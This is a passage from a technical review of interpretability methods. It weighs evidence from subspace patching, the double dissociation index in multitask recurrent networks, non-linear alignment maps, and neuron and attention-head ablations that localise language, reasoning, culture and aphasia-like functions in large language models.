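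Wu and colleagues also argue that a direction that switches only 4.2% of answers has not captured anything relevant. They warn that the fall in logit difference can exaggerate an effect. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference halves, but the answer stays the same. But GPT-2's average logit difference on this task is much larger, at about 3.5. A fall of 46.7% would reduce the odds in favour of the right name from about 33:1 to about 6:1. Makelov and colleagues argue that such a shift matters because several components contribute to the answer, and three shifts of this size would reverse it.

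Wu and colleagues' reply is stronger on a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues changed a model's answers to factual questions. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Wu and colleagues object that a direction learned from one pair may only force that particular answer. The objection does not apply to the name task, where Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on new names and sentence templates.

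### What remains in dispute

The two groups agree on most of the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and found that the learned direction switched about 70% of answers when applied in the running vector and 4% when applied in the MLP. The groups disagree about what an effect through a normally idle direction means. Makelov and colleagues think the MLP takes no part in the task. They concede that it could contain two subspaces that both carry the signal and cancel each other out, but consider such exact cancellation unlikely. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case of such an effect as a discovery about the network's latent structure, not an illusion.

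In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose comparing the effect of a learned direction with the effect of replacing the whole state at the same place. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts push the output the other way. They find that training a direction to have a larger effect tends to select parts whose effect exceeds that of the whole.

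This comparison shows how much of an effect the network itself produces, but it cannot identify illusions. In GPT-2, the direction that Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine also has a larger effect than the whole state (140.7% versus 123.6%). In the toy network, the illusory direction has the same effect as the whole state.

Tanyel and Ayvaz also re-examined a sentiment direction that Tigges and colleagues had reported in a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. Replacing that direction throughout a layer had 109.8% of the effect of replacing the layer's entire state. In the repeat, the figure was 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, so replacing the direction did not reliably have a larger effect than replacing the entire state. Tanyel and Ayvaz studied replacement, not removal, and they leave open what the corresponding comparison for an ablation should be.

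## Two tasks in one recurrent network: neurons against subspaces

Removing everything a network uses for a whole task is a much larger operation than removing one property's direction, as with parts of speech. Saha, Bergen and Khosla attempted the larger removal in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They trained recurrent networks on 11 tasks of the kind neuroscientists give to people and animals, then searched each network's activations for one part that mattered only to one task and another that mattered only to a second.

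Each network had 256 units and learned 11 tasks, with an input signalling which one to perform. The main comparison is between two tasks with little in common. In Anti, the network receives a stimulus at a point on a circle and must respond in the opposite direction. In DM1, it receives two stimuli and must respond in the direction of the stronger one. Some networks had softplus units, whose output ln(1 + *eˣ*) is always positive, and others had tanh units, whose output lies between −1 and 1. Both kinds reached more than 95% accuracy on every task.

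### Why tanh units look unspecialised

To measure a unit's specialisation, Saha and colleagues compared how much its activation varied across trials of each task. If $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the two variances, the measure is

$$\frac{V_A - V_B}{V_A + V_B}$$

This has the same form as the class selectivity index, with variances in place of averages. A value above 0.5 or below −0.5 means that the unit's variance was more than three times as large in one task as in the other. By this standard, 74% of softplus units were specialised for Anti or DM1, but only 30% of tanh units were. Earlier researchers had concluded from the same contrast that tanh networks lack modular structure.

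Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo disagreed in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (2024). They trained networks on 15 similar tasks and compared which parts of the tasks used the same units. The pattern of similarities was much the same in tanh networks as in the others, so they concluded that tanh networks also have clusters, but "not aligned to unit axes".

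Their explanation is that a network has to keep activity for different computations perpendicular to stop it interfering. The dot product of two activity patterns **g** and **h** is the sum of the products $g_i h_i$. If no activation can be negative, this sum is zero only when no unit is active in both patterns, so perpendicular patterns have to use different units. With negative values allowed, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular even though both patterns use both units. (Softplus units never quite reach zero, but Driscoll and colleagues also penalised activity in training, which keeps unneeded units close to it.)

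They also lesioned clusters of units in a softplus network and worked out why the damage was selective. In tasks with a memory delay, the network holds a direction by settling into one of a ring of stable states. When it is time to respond, the ring turns so that the output units can read it. Silencing one cluster largely prevented this turn, and performance fell only on tasks with a delayed response. The states the network reached during the stimulus hardly changed. The experiment therefore shows which operation failed as well as which tasks were affected.

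For tanh networks, however, Driscoll and colleagues inferred the clusters from correlations. Saha and colleagues tested the idea by ablation.

### Sorting, rotating and reshaping the space

Their method multiplies the activations **h** by a matrix *Q* and divides the result into three blocks:

$$\mathbf{z} = Q\mathbf{h} = [\mathbf{z}_A,\ \mathbf{z}_B,\ \mathbf{z}_{res}]$$

The first block is meant for task A, the second for task B, and the residual holds everything else. Saha and colleagues define three levels of separability by which maps they allow for *Q*. At the strictest level, *Q* can only sort the neurons into groups. At the next, it can rotate the space. At the loosest, it can be any invertible linear map within a limit on how unevenly it stretches the space. Each level also allows the maps from the level before it.

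A small example shows what the third level adds. Suppose two functions have strengths *a* and *b* and lie along the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), so that **h** = (*a* + 0.6*b*, 0.8*b*). No rotation can give each function its own axis, because the directions aren't perpendicular. But a linear map can:

$$z_1 = h_1 - 0.75\,h_2 = a, \qquad z_2 = 1.25\,h_2 = b$$

Setting $z_1$ to zero and transforming back gives (0.6*b*, 0.8*b*), which removes *a* and leaves *b* unchanged. Projecting out the direction (1, 0) would have left *b* with only 64% of its strength. A linear map can therefore avoid the collateral loss from overlapping directions if there are no more directions than dimensions, so it could not separate the three features in the hand-worked triangle.

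The limit on stretching applies to the condition number, which is the most that *Q* stretches any direction divided by the least. It is 1 for a rotation and 2 in this example. If the two directions had a dot product of 0.98 instead of 0.6, it would be about 10. Without a limit, a map could separate tasks using tiny differences in activity.

Saha and colleagues trained *Q* to make each block sufficient for its task, meaning that a linear readout of $\mathbf{z}_A$ alone should give the right answers on task A, and likewise for B. To test this, they ran the network on new trials. At every time step, they set one block to zero, transformed the state back and let the network continue.

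### The double dissociation index

They summarise the damage in one number:

$$\mathrm{DDI} = \max\Big(\min(\Delta_1^{sel}, \Delta_2^{sel}) - \max(\Delta_1^{col}, \Delta_2^{col}),\ 0\Big)$$

Here $\Delta^{sel}$ is the loss of accuracy on the task an ablation targets, and $\Delta^{col}$ is the collateral loss on the other task. The index is the smaller of the two $\Delta^{sel}$ values minus the larger of the two $\Delta^{col}$ values.

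A second set of networks provides a worked example. Ten tanh networks received noisy evidence about both motion and colour, and a context signal told them which to report. These are their average accuracies:

| Ablated | Motion task | Colour task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended losses are 36.4 and 31.4 points and the collateral losses are 3.6 and 2.6, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036 ≈ 0.28. The index can hardly exceed 0.37 here, because each trial has two possible answers and a network reduced to guessing would lose only 37 points. The result is about three quarters of that maximum, although Saha and colleagues describe the index as approaching 1 for a perfect dissociation.

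An index of 0 is also hard to interpret, because it can occur even when there is a double dissociation. Suppose one ablation lowers performance by 60 points on task A and 35 on task B, while the other lowers it by 30 points on task B and not at all on task A. Each ablation impairs its intended task more than the other task, which is a double dissociation in the usual sense. But the index is 0 because the smaller intended loss (30) is less than the larger collateral loss (35).

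### Neurons that don't separate and subspaces that do

For Anti and DM1, the results were:

| How the tasks were separated | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons ranked by specialisation | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Best sorting of neurons found | between 0.59 and 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, removing the neurons most specialised for one task damaged the other task too much to give a clear double dissociation. Removing subspaces of the same network did give one. So when ablating neurons fails to dissociate two tasks, this shows only that the chosen groups of neurons don't separate them. The tasks may still rely on different computations.

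Even that conclusion depends on how well the search worked. In the softplus network, the linear map scored slightly lower than the rotation. Every rotation is also a linear map, so the search must have missed a better linear map. Each score is therefore only a lower bound on the best possible score at its level. A better sorting of the tanh neurons could exist too, but it would have to score far above 0.08 to match the rotation.

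The tanh network was still less separable than the softplus network under every kind of map, so its low scores for neurons came only partly from the choice of axes.

In the motion and colour networks, the index stayed near zero for both neurons and rotations at every subspace size tested, from 2 to 50 dimensions, while a linear map reached 0.28 with 15 dimensions per task. The direction that best predicted the motion evidence accounted for 77% of its variance, and the one for colour accounted for 76%, but projecting out either direction changed accuracy by less than half a point. The networks plainly need this information, so other directions must still have supplied it.

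### Could the search create a dissociation?

A linear map can produce a double dissociation between tasks that share everything. Suppose two tasks both take their answer from the sign of one signal *s*, which is 1 or −1. Two other units only register which task is under way: $t_A$ is 1 during task A and 0 during task B, and $t_B$ is the reverse. Now let

$$z_A = t_A, \qquad z_B = t_B, \qquad z_{res} = s - 2t_A - 2t_B$$

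Transforming back gives *s* = $z_{res}$ + 2$z_A$ + 2$z_B$. During task A, setting $z_A$ to zero lowers *s* by 2, so the answer is always negative and accuracy falls to chance. During task B, $z_A$ is already zero, so nothing changes. Ablating $z_B$ reduces accuracy to chance on task B and leaves task A unchanged. The tasks dissociate perfectly even though both rely on the same signal. The map's condition number is only about 10, so a moderate limit on stretching would not exclude it.

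The networks of Saha and colleagues receive a signal for the current task. The training objective discourages $\mathbf{z}_A$ from holding only this signal, because $\mathbf{z}_A$ has to contain the answer to task A, and $t_A$ does not. But a block with several dimensions could hold both the answer and the task signal. Saha and colleagues also saved *Q* every 100 rounds of training and kept the version with the largest estimated losses on the intended tasks, which could favour blocks that hold the task signal.

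The most informative control applies the same search to tasks that ought to overlap. Saha and colleagues paired DM1 with a version that adds a delay between the stimuli, and with a version in which the network has to ignore a second set of stimuli. For each pair, they took the highest index from all the sizes and condition-number settings they tried for the linear map:

| Pair | Softplus network | Tanh network |
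|---|---|---|
| Anti and DM1 | 0.704 | 0.472 |
| DM1 and DM1 with a delay | 0.052 | 0.000 |
| DM1 and DM1 with stimuli to ignore | 0.048 | 0.002 |

The task signal was available in all three pairs, so a search that tended to exploit it should have separated the overlapping tasks too. The failures also fit Driscoll and colleagues' finding that tasks with similar requirements reuse the same dynamics. But there is no independent measure of how much these networks share between tasks. One could test the search on a network built by hand to use one computation for both tasks, where the right answer is known.

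Two other controls used the motion and colour networks, where the learned maps averaged 0.261. Random maps with the same amounts of stretching averaged 0.0009. This rules out stretching alone as the cause of the effect, but it doesn't test whether the search could create it, because random maps involve no search. Saha and colleagues also repeated the search with the correct answers shuffled and got 0.010. The context signal was still present in the activations, so this is some evidence against the shortcut. It is weaker than the evidence from overlapping tasks, because with shuffled answers no subspace can be sufficient for either task, so the search has little to guide it.

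None of these controls varies the replacement value, and zero may not be neutral in the new coordinates either. Holding each block at its average for the current task would be a useful check. In the shortcut above, $z_A$ always equals 1 during task A, so this replacement would change nothing and the false dissociation would disappear.

### What both tasks need

The residual also limits the claim of modularity. In the motion and colour networks, removing it lowered accuracy on each task by about 15 points, or 40% of the way from normal performance to guessing. The index does not include this loss, so two tasks can score high on it even if both depend heavily on a shared part.

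Saha and colleagues conclude that the residual holds information that is shared or redundant. Sharing is more plausible than pure redundancy, because both tasks use the same context signal and the same two outputs, and removing a spare copy should not cause a loss. The size of the intervention may also explain part of the loss. If each task's subspace has 15 dimensions, the residual has the other 226, and setting them all to zero could easily produce an off-distribution state.

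Removing the residual leaves both task subspaces intact, but the network then gets only 72% of trials right. The subspaces are therefore "sufficient" only in a limited sense. Each may contain enough information for a readout trained on it, but the network's later steps need more. The results support two partly separate computations that rely on shared machinery, rather than two self-contained modules.

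### When the map is too powerful

Linear maps are a small subset of the maps a researcher could use. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that test whether a network implements a given algorithm. These methods look for a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables such that swapping values in the network changes its output as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any invertible function, such a map exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, so finding one is no evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

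The proof makes some further assumptions, which they consider reasonable. The possible inputs must be countable, and the network must have enough layers and units to match the order of the algorithm's steps. Every input must produce a different state in each layer, and some state in each layer must lead to each possible output. Under these conditions, a map can work like a lookup table. It can identify the input from the state and then choose a state that leads to the output the algorithm requires, so the algorithm is built into the map, whatever the network does.

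The problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible non-linear maps on language models doing the name task described earlier. The maps matched the proposed algorithm perfectly even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. When the test sentences used names that were not in the maps' training data, the alignment largely failed.

The theorem does not apply to Saha and colleagues' maps, which are linear. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the scores for rotations followed a language model's progress on the task much more closely than the scores for non-linear maps did. But rotations sometimes scored higher than the model, so even they may have learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be allowed to be.

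This makes the tanh result for Anti and DM1 more convincing than the one for motion and colour. A rotation already achieved 0.37 for Anti and DM1, while the result for motion and colour depended entirely on the most flexible maps. Sutter and colleagues' test with new names also suggests testing both results more strictly, by training the map on some stimuli and ablating on others. Saha and colleagues used new trials, but apparently from the same range of stimuli.

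### Images and sentences

Saha and colleagues extend their claim to content and style in vision models, and to grammar and meaning in language models. The abstract describes these as dissociating under ablation, but the evidence comes from nearest-neighbour retrieval, which finds the inputs whose activations within a subspace are most similar to those of a given input.

For images, they rendered 100 scenes in 100 artistic styles, so each picture shared its scene with 99 others and its style with another 99. They then found each picture's 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace of the vision model Swin-Base. After a linear map, neighbours in the style subspace shared the picture's style 16 times as often as neighbours in the content subspace did, and neighbours in the content subspace shared its scene 5.3 times as often as those in the style subspace. When they only sorted the neurons, without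 a linear map, both ratios were close to 1. The separation was weak in one family of networks, the ResNets, even with a linear map.

For language models, they tested whether a sentence's nearest neighbours were paraphrases or sentences with the same grammatical structure but different words. Linear maps and rotations again separated the two much better than sorting did.

Training the map on shuffled content and style labels gave ratios near 1, so the map was not just memorising arbitrary groups. But retrieval measures how the transformed activations are arranged, not how the model uses them. Stretching a direction changes which neighbours are nearest, even if later layers don't use that direction. Some of the maps for images had condition numbers around 10,000, so they could magnify tiny differences in the original activations.

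These results therefore show that the information is separable, but not that the models' computations are. To test the computations, Saha and colleagues suggest projecting out the content subspace and checking whether the model fails to recognise objects but can still judge textures.

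## Language and reasoning neurons in large language models

Unlike Saha and colleagues, Han, Andreas and colleagues ran ablations on their language models, which they describe in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They ablated groups of neurons rather than subspaces. They found that the neurons most important for one grammar task usually matter for other grammar tasks but hardly at all for arithmetic, and found similar separations between three kinds of reasoning. The study covers 46 tasks and six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, which makes it the strongest recent evidence of a dissociation between groups of neurons.

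The tasks belong to four domains, which Han and colleagues matched to four networks in the human brain. Eight tasks test language, 20 test formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine test physical reasoning (such as whether an object floats), and nine test social reasoning (such as how someone feels after losing a competition). The matching is partly a hypothesis, because many of these exact tasks have not been tested on people in a brain scanner.

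### Choosing neurons from matched pairs

Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and therefore have different right answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". In an arithmetic task, a pair might be "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". Han and colleagues kept only the pairs in which a model got both answers right.

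The models have between one and three million neurons, too many to replace one at a time. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every replacement at once. It runs the model on both prompts and calculates a gradient for each neuron, which is the rate at which the logit difference *L* between the two answers changes with that neuron's activation. The score of neuron *i* is

$$\big(h_i(x) - h_i(\tilde{x})\big)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i}$$

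where *x* is the original prompt and $\tilde{x}$ the alternative. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the original and 1 on the alternative, and each unit of activation adds 0.2 to the logit difference. Its score is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, so giving the neuron its alternative value should lower the logit difference by about 0.4. A neuron with the same activation on both prompts scores zero, however much the answer depends on it. So does a perfectly dormant backup, whose gradient is zero.

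Han and colleagues summed each neuron's scores over all pairs in a task and selected the top 0.1%, which is 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They scored neurons only at the last position of the prompt, just before the answer.

### Losses within and across domains

They then tested the neurons selected on one task while the model performed another. If they had selected neurons on addition and were testing verb agreement, the model read "The keys on the table" while those neurons took the values they have on "The key on the table". They did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not:

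| Domain of the replaced neurons | Loss on other tasks in that domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The dissociation between language and reasoning holds in both directions, since replacing the neurons of the other domains lowered accuracy on language tasks by only 0.4 points. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning. Replacing the social neurons lowered accuracy on social tasks by 7.9 points, and replacing those of other domains lowered it by 3.7, but the difference was not statistically significant.

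The average of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning, which supplies 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs because it has so many tasks. If the four domains are weighted equally, the average loss is 19.1 points within domains and 2.4 points across them, still a ratio of about eight to one.

The selected neurons also overlapped more within domains than across them. Han and colleagues measured overlap as the number of neurons two tasks share divided by the number selected for either, and found averages of 12.9% within domains and 3.0% across them. Since the sets are equally large, two tasks in the same domain share about 23% of their selected neurons, and two tasks in different domains share about 6%. Two random sets of this size would share 0.1%, so even tasks in different domains share far more neurons than chance would produce.

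Specialisation also depends on how many neurons one selects. With the top 5%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. In Qwen2.5-32B, the model used for this check, replacing the top 5% lowered accuracy by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 across them. Some of the extra overlap follows mathematically from selecting larger sets, but the losses show that the domains separate well only among the highest-ranked neurons.

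### Selective groups of polysemantic neurons

Losses like these can occur even when each neuron does several things. For example, a network of 2 million neurons would hold 200,000 features if each neuron carried ten unrelated features and each feature occupied 100 neurons. If arithmetic used 20 of these features, and they shared no neurons, they would occupy 2,000 neurons, or 0.1% of the total.

Ablating those 2,000 neurons removes arithmetic completely. Each neuron also carries nine other features, so the ablation removes 18,000 of the roughly 20 million places where the network stores features other than arithmetic. If these features are spread across neurons at random, each loses about 0.09% of its neurons on average. The network would then perform almost normally on tests of grammar or physics, even though every ablated neuron is polysemantic.

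The results of Han and colleagues concern groups of neurons, so they do not justify calling any single neuron an arithmetic neuron. They also do not show that the groups matter only for their own domain, because the 46 tasks tested leave out most of what a language model can do.

### What a matched pair hides

The method could also produce a dissociation between tasks that need the same neurons. Suppose a later layer multiplies the activations of two neurons, *a* and *b*, and the sign of the product determines the answer to both task X and task Y. In the pairs for X, *a* changes from 1 to −1 while *b* stays at 1, and in the pairs for Y the roles are reversed.

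Attribution patching selects only *a* for task X and only *b* for task Y. Replacing *a* with its alternative value reverses every answer on X. On Y, the alternative value of *a* is also 1, so the replacement changes nothing. Replacing *b* reverses every answer on Y and changes nothing on X. This is a perfect double dissociation, yet setting either neuron to zero would destroy performance on both tasks.

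To find out whether the real neurons are like this, one has to replace them with values that do not come from the matched prompt. Han and colleagues did so in Qwen2.5-32B, using zero and mean ablation. In each cell below, the first number is the loss within the domain and the second is the loss in other domains, in points:

| Domain | Alternative value | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
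| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The losses in other domains stayed small even with zero ablation, so the selected neurons are not like *a* and *b*. This answers the objection well, though the evidence comes from one model.

The same table shows that much of the original damage came from reversing the neurons' signal, which gives the rest of the model misleading input, rather than from removing it. Zeroing the formal reasoning neurons lowered performance by 6.2 points, less than a fifth of the loss from reversing them. Zeroing the social reasoning neurons lowered performance by only 1.5 points. The model therefore keeps most of its performance in each domain without these neurons, either because other components do the same work or because the selected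 neurons were only a small part of what the tasks use.

Zeroing the selected neurons cannot show what the unselected ones do. A neuron that has the same activation on both prompts of every pair is not selected for any task, even if all 46 tasks depend on it. Many of the reasoning problems are written in English sentences, so the model has to process grammar to solve them, yet zeroing the language neurons lowered accuracy in the other domains by only 0.7 points. The selected neurons therefore can't be the model's whole language system. Six of the eight language tasks come from a grammar test in which the model must choose between two forms, such as "boy" and "boys", and the neurons may mainly help it make such choices at the last step.

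### Controls for the prompts

Tasks in the same domain often use similar words, which could explain why they share neurons. Han and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 Small, which has learned many of the words but cannot do most of the tasks. It got both answers right in 77% of the language pairs, but in 3% to 9% of the reasoning pairs, where random guessing would get 25%. It scored below chance because it tended to give the same answer to both prompts.

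GPT-2's neurons overlapped 2.7 times as much within domains as across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, GPT-2's ratio fell to 1.6 and was barely significant. The prompt pairs alone therefore don't produce the four groups in every network. But if a model hardly distinguishes the two prompts in a pair, its attribution scores may be mostly noise, which would reduce the overlap regardless of what causes it in the large models. A more informative control would be a model that solves the problems without the supposed reasoning, for instance by associating certain words with certain answers.

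Han and colleagues also grouped the tasks by prompt similarity, using four different measures. They scored each grouping by its agreement with the four domains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78, while the best prompt measure, which compares the meanings of whole sentences, scored 0.39. Belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after they adjusted for each measure, although the effect was much smaller after adjusting for sentence meaning (0.14) than for the other three (0.38 to 0.47).

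So similar prompts explain part of the overlap but not all of it. These controls compare only the prompts, not the answers. The arithmetic tasks all end in a number, and neurons selected just before the answer might help the model write numbers rather than calculate them. That cannot be the full explanation, because formal reasoning also includes logic tasks whose answers are words or formulas. Ablating the arithmetic neurons and testing the model on copying numbers would show how much of the loss comes from difficulty writing numbers.

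### Comparison with random neurons

In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) selected 5,228 neurons in Llama-3-8B, or 1.1% of the total, that contributed to predicting nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. Disabling them all changed the next word's part of speech in an average of 41.2% of cases. As a control, they disabled the same number of random neurons, which changed it in about 3.6%.

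The number of disabled neurons therefore does not explain the effect. But Saki Norouzi and colleagues selected neurons with a large influence on the model's predictions, and most randomly chosen neurons have little. Any equally influential group might have done much more damage than the random one. Han and colleagues' comparison across domains handles this better, because each group of neurons known to matter for one task serves as the control for another.

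In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Namazifard and Galke (2025) looked for neurons that were active much more often on texts from some of six cultures than on texts from the others. Zeroing a culture's neurons made the model worse at predicting texts from that culture and had little effect on the other five. Zeroing random groups of the same size had a negligible effect on all six.

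Here the random control does not account for how the neurons were selected. The method picks neurons that are rarely active on other cultures' texts, so zeroing them would mostly leave performance on those cultures unchanged, whatever the neurons do. The loss on the matching culture is more informative, since the neurons could have been active without affecting the model's output. A stronger control would use neurons that are just as active on that culture's texts but also active on the others.

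### Impairments found on one story

An attempt to produce specific language disorders in a model shows why ablation studies need to test other tasks too. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for attention heads whose removal makes a model write like a person with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases that often lack grammatical words. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently, but their speech has little content.

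The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia, along with examples of the gibberish that damaged models produce. They asked each model to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They zeroed each head separately and ranked the heads by how strongly the classifier detected the target disorder in the model's answer. They then removed heads cumulatively in that order until the classifier's probability passed 50%, and restored any that were not needed.

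The search targeted Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia or aphasia of any type, and succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts across 11 models. The successful lesions contained one to 578 heads. But they almost never had the same effect on another prompt. In four models, the researchers compared lesions found on the two tasks for the same target. Only one of these 18 lesions produced its target on both tasks, and its target was aphasia of any type. The lesions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia produced the targeted type in only one of 184 answers to new prompts.

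The lesioned models correctly answered a median of 4 of 15 short comprehension and repetition questions, compared with 8.5 for the intact models. They also gave lower probabilities to the right answers in tests of world history and global facts. The lesions therefore caused broad damage, but the specific disorder appeared almost only in the answer used to find the lesions.

A search of this kind can succeed without finding a part that has its own function. It may try thousands of lesions and judge each by a single answer, so an answer can match the target by chance. One of the answers classified as Broca's aphasia was "You have to ask for it!", which is an ordinary sentence. The lesions were also fragile. Restoring the normal output of a single head while the model read the prompt usually removed the disorder, and in 80% of those cases the classifier labelled the new answer as gibberish.

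*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* concludes that language functions can be isolated to discrete circuits, but it also describes them as densely entangled, which fits the evidence better. Lesions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia in the same model and task shared a median of 54% of the attention heads in the smaller lesion. When lesions for the same target impairment on the two tasks shared heads, removing only those heads never produced the impairment.

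The failure also occurred with other search methods. Across all the methods the researchers tried, 282 successful lesions gave a usable answer on the other task, and only 24 of them produced their target there.

These results do not contradict those of Han and colleagues, who measured accuracy rather than the style of a free answer and selected neurons using hundreds or thousands of pairs instead of one answer. The amount of data may matter a great deal. When the aphasia researchers instead added a direction calculated from the average activations on many patients' transcripts, the classifier found the intended type in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts. This shows that the direction can produce the disorder, but not that a healthy model depends on it.

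### Other tasks, models and selection methods

Han and colleagues avoid the main weakness of the aphasia search by testing on a different task, because replacing neurons that matter only for the examples used to select them would not impair performance on a new task. The strength of this test depends on how different the new task is. Three of the eight language tasks test whether the model matches "this" or "these" to a noun, and eight of the nine arithmetic tasks cover four kinds of calculation, each written once in digits and once in words. Losses across such similar tasks are weak evidence of a system for a whole domain. A loss in logic after replacing neurons selected on computer code would be much stronger evidence, but the domain averages combine comparisons between similar tasks with comparisons between dissimilar ones.

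Seven of the nine physical reasoning tasks use the same prompt template, with two solved examples followed by a new case. Some of the neurons these tasks share may help the model follow the template. Selecting neurons with one format and testing them with another would separate template-following from physical reasoning.

The pattern appeared in all six models, which come from four families, so it is not an accident of one training run. But all six results come from the same tasks and the same method of selecting neurons, so any bias in either would affect all six.

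Agreement between different selection methods would address this, and so far the methods agree more on language than on reasoning. Han and colleagues mention that AlKhamissi and colleagues selected neurons with a functional localizer and also found them important for language tasks, but that the same approach gave mixed results for reasoning. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, which analyses models as networks linking skills, datasets and components, found distinct clusters but not the highly localised specialisation seen in some brains.

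The kind of error a model makes can provide further evidence. Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. Zeroing the language neurons caused grammatical mistakes but left the physics correct, while zeroing the physical reasoning neurons led to wrong conclusions in grammatical sentences. We would expect this if the two groups contribute to different operations, but it is a single example, and it required zeroing the top 5% of neurons rather than the top 0.1%. A proper test would score grammar and physics separately in many such answers.
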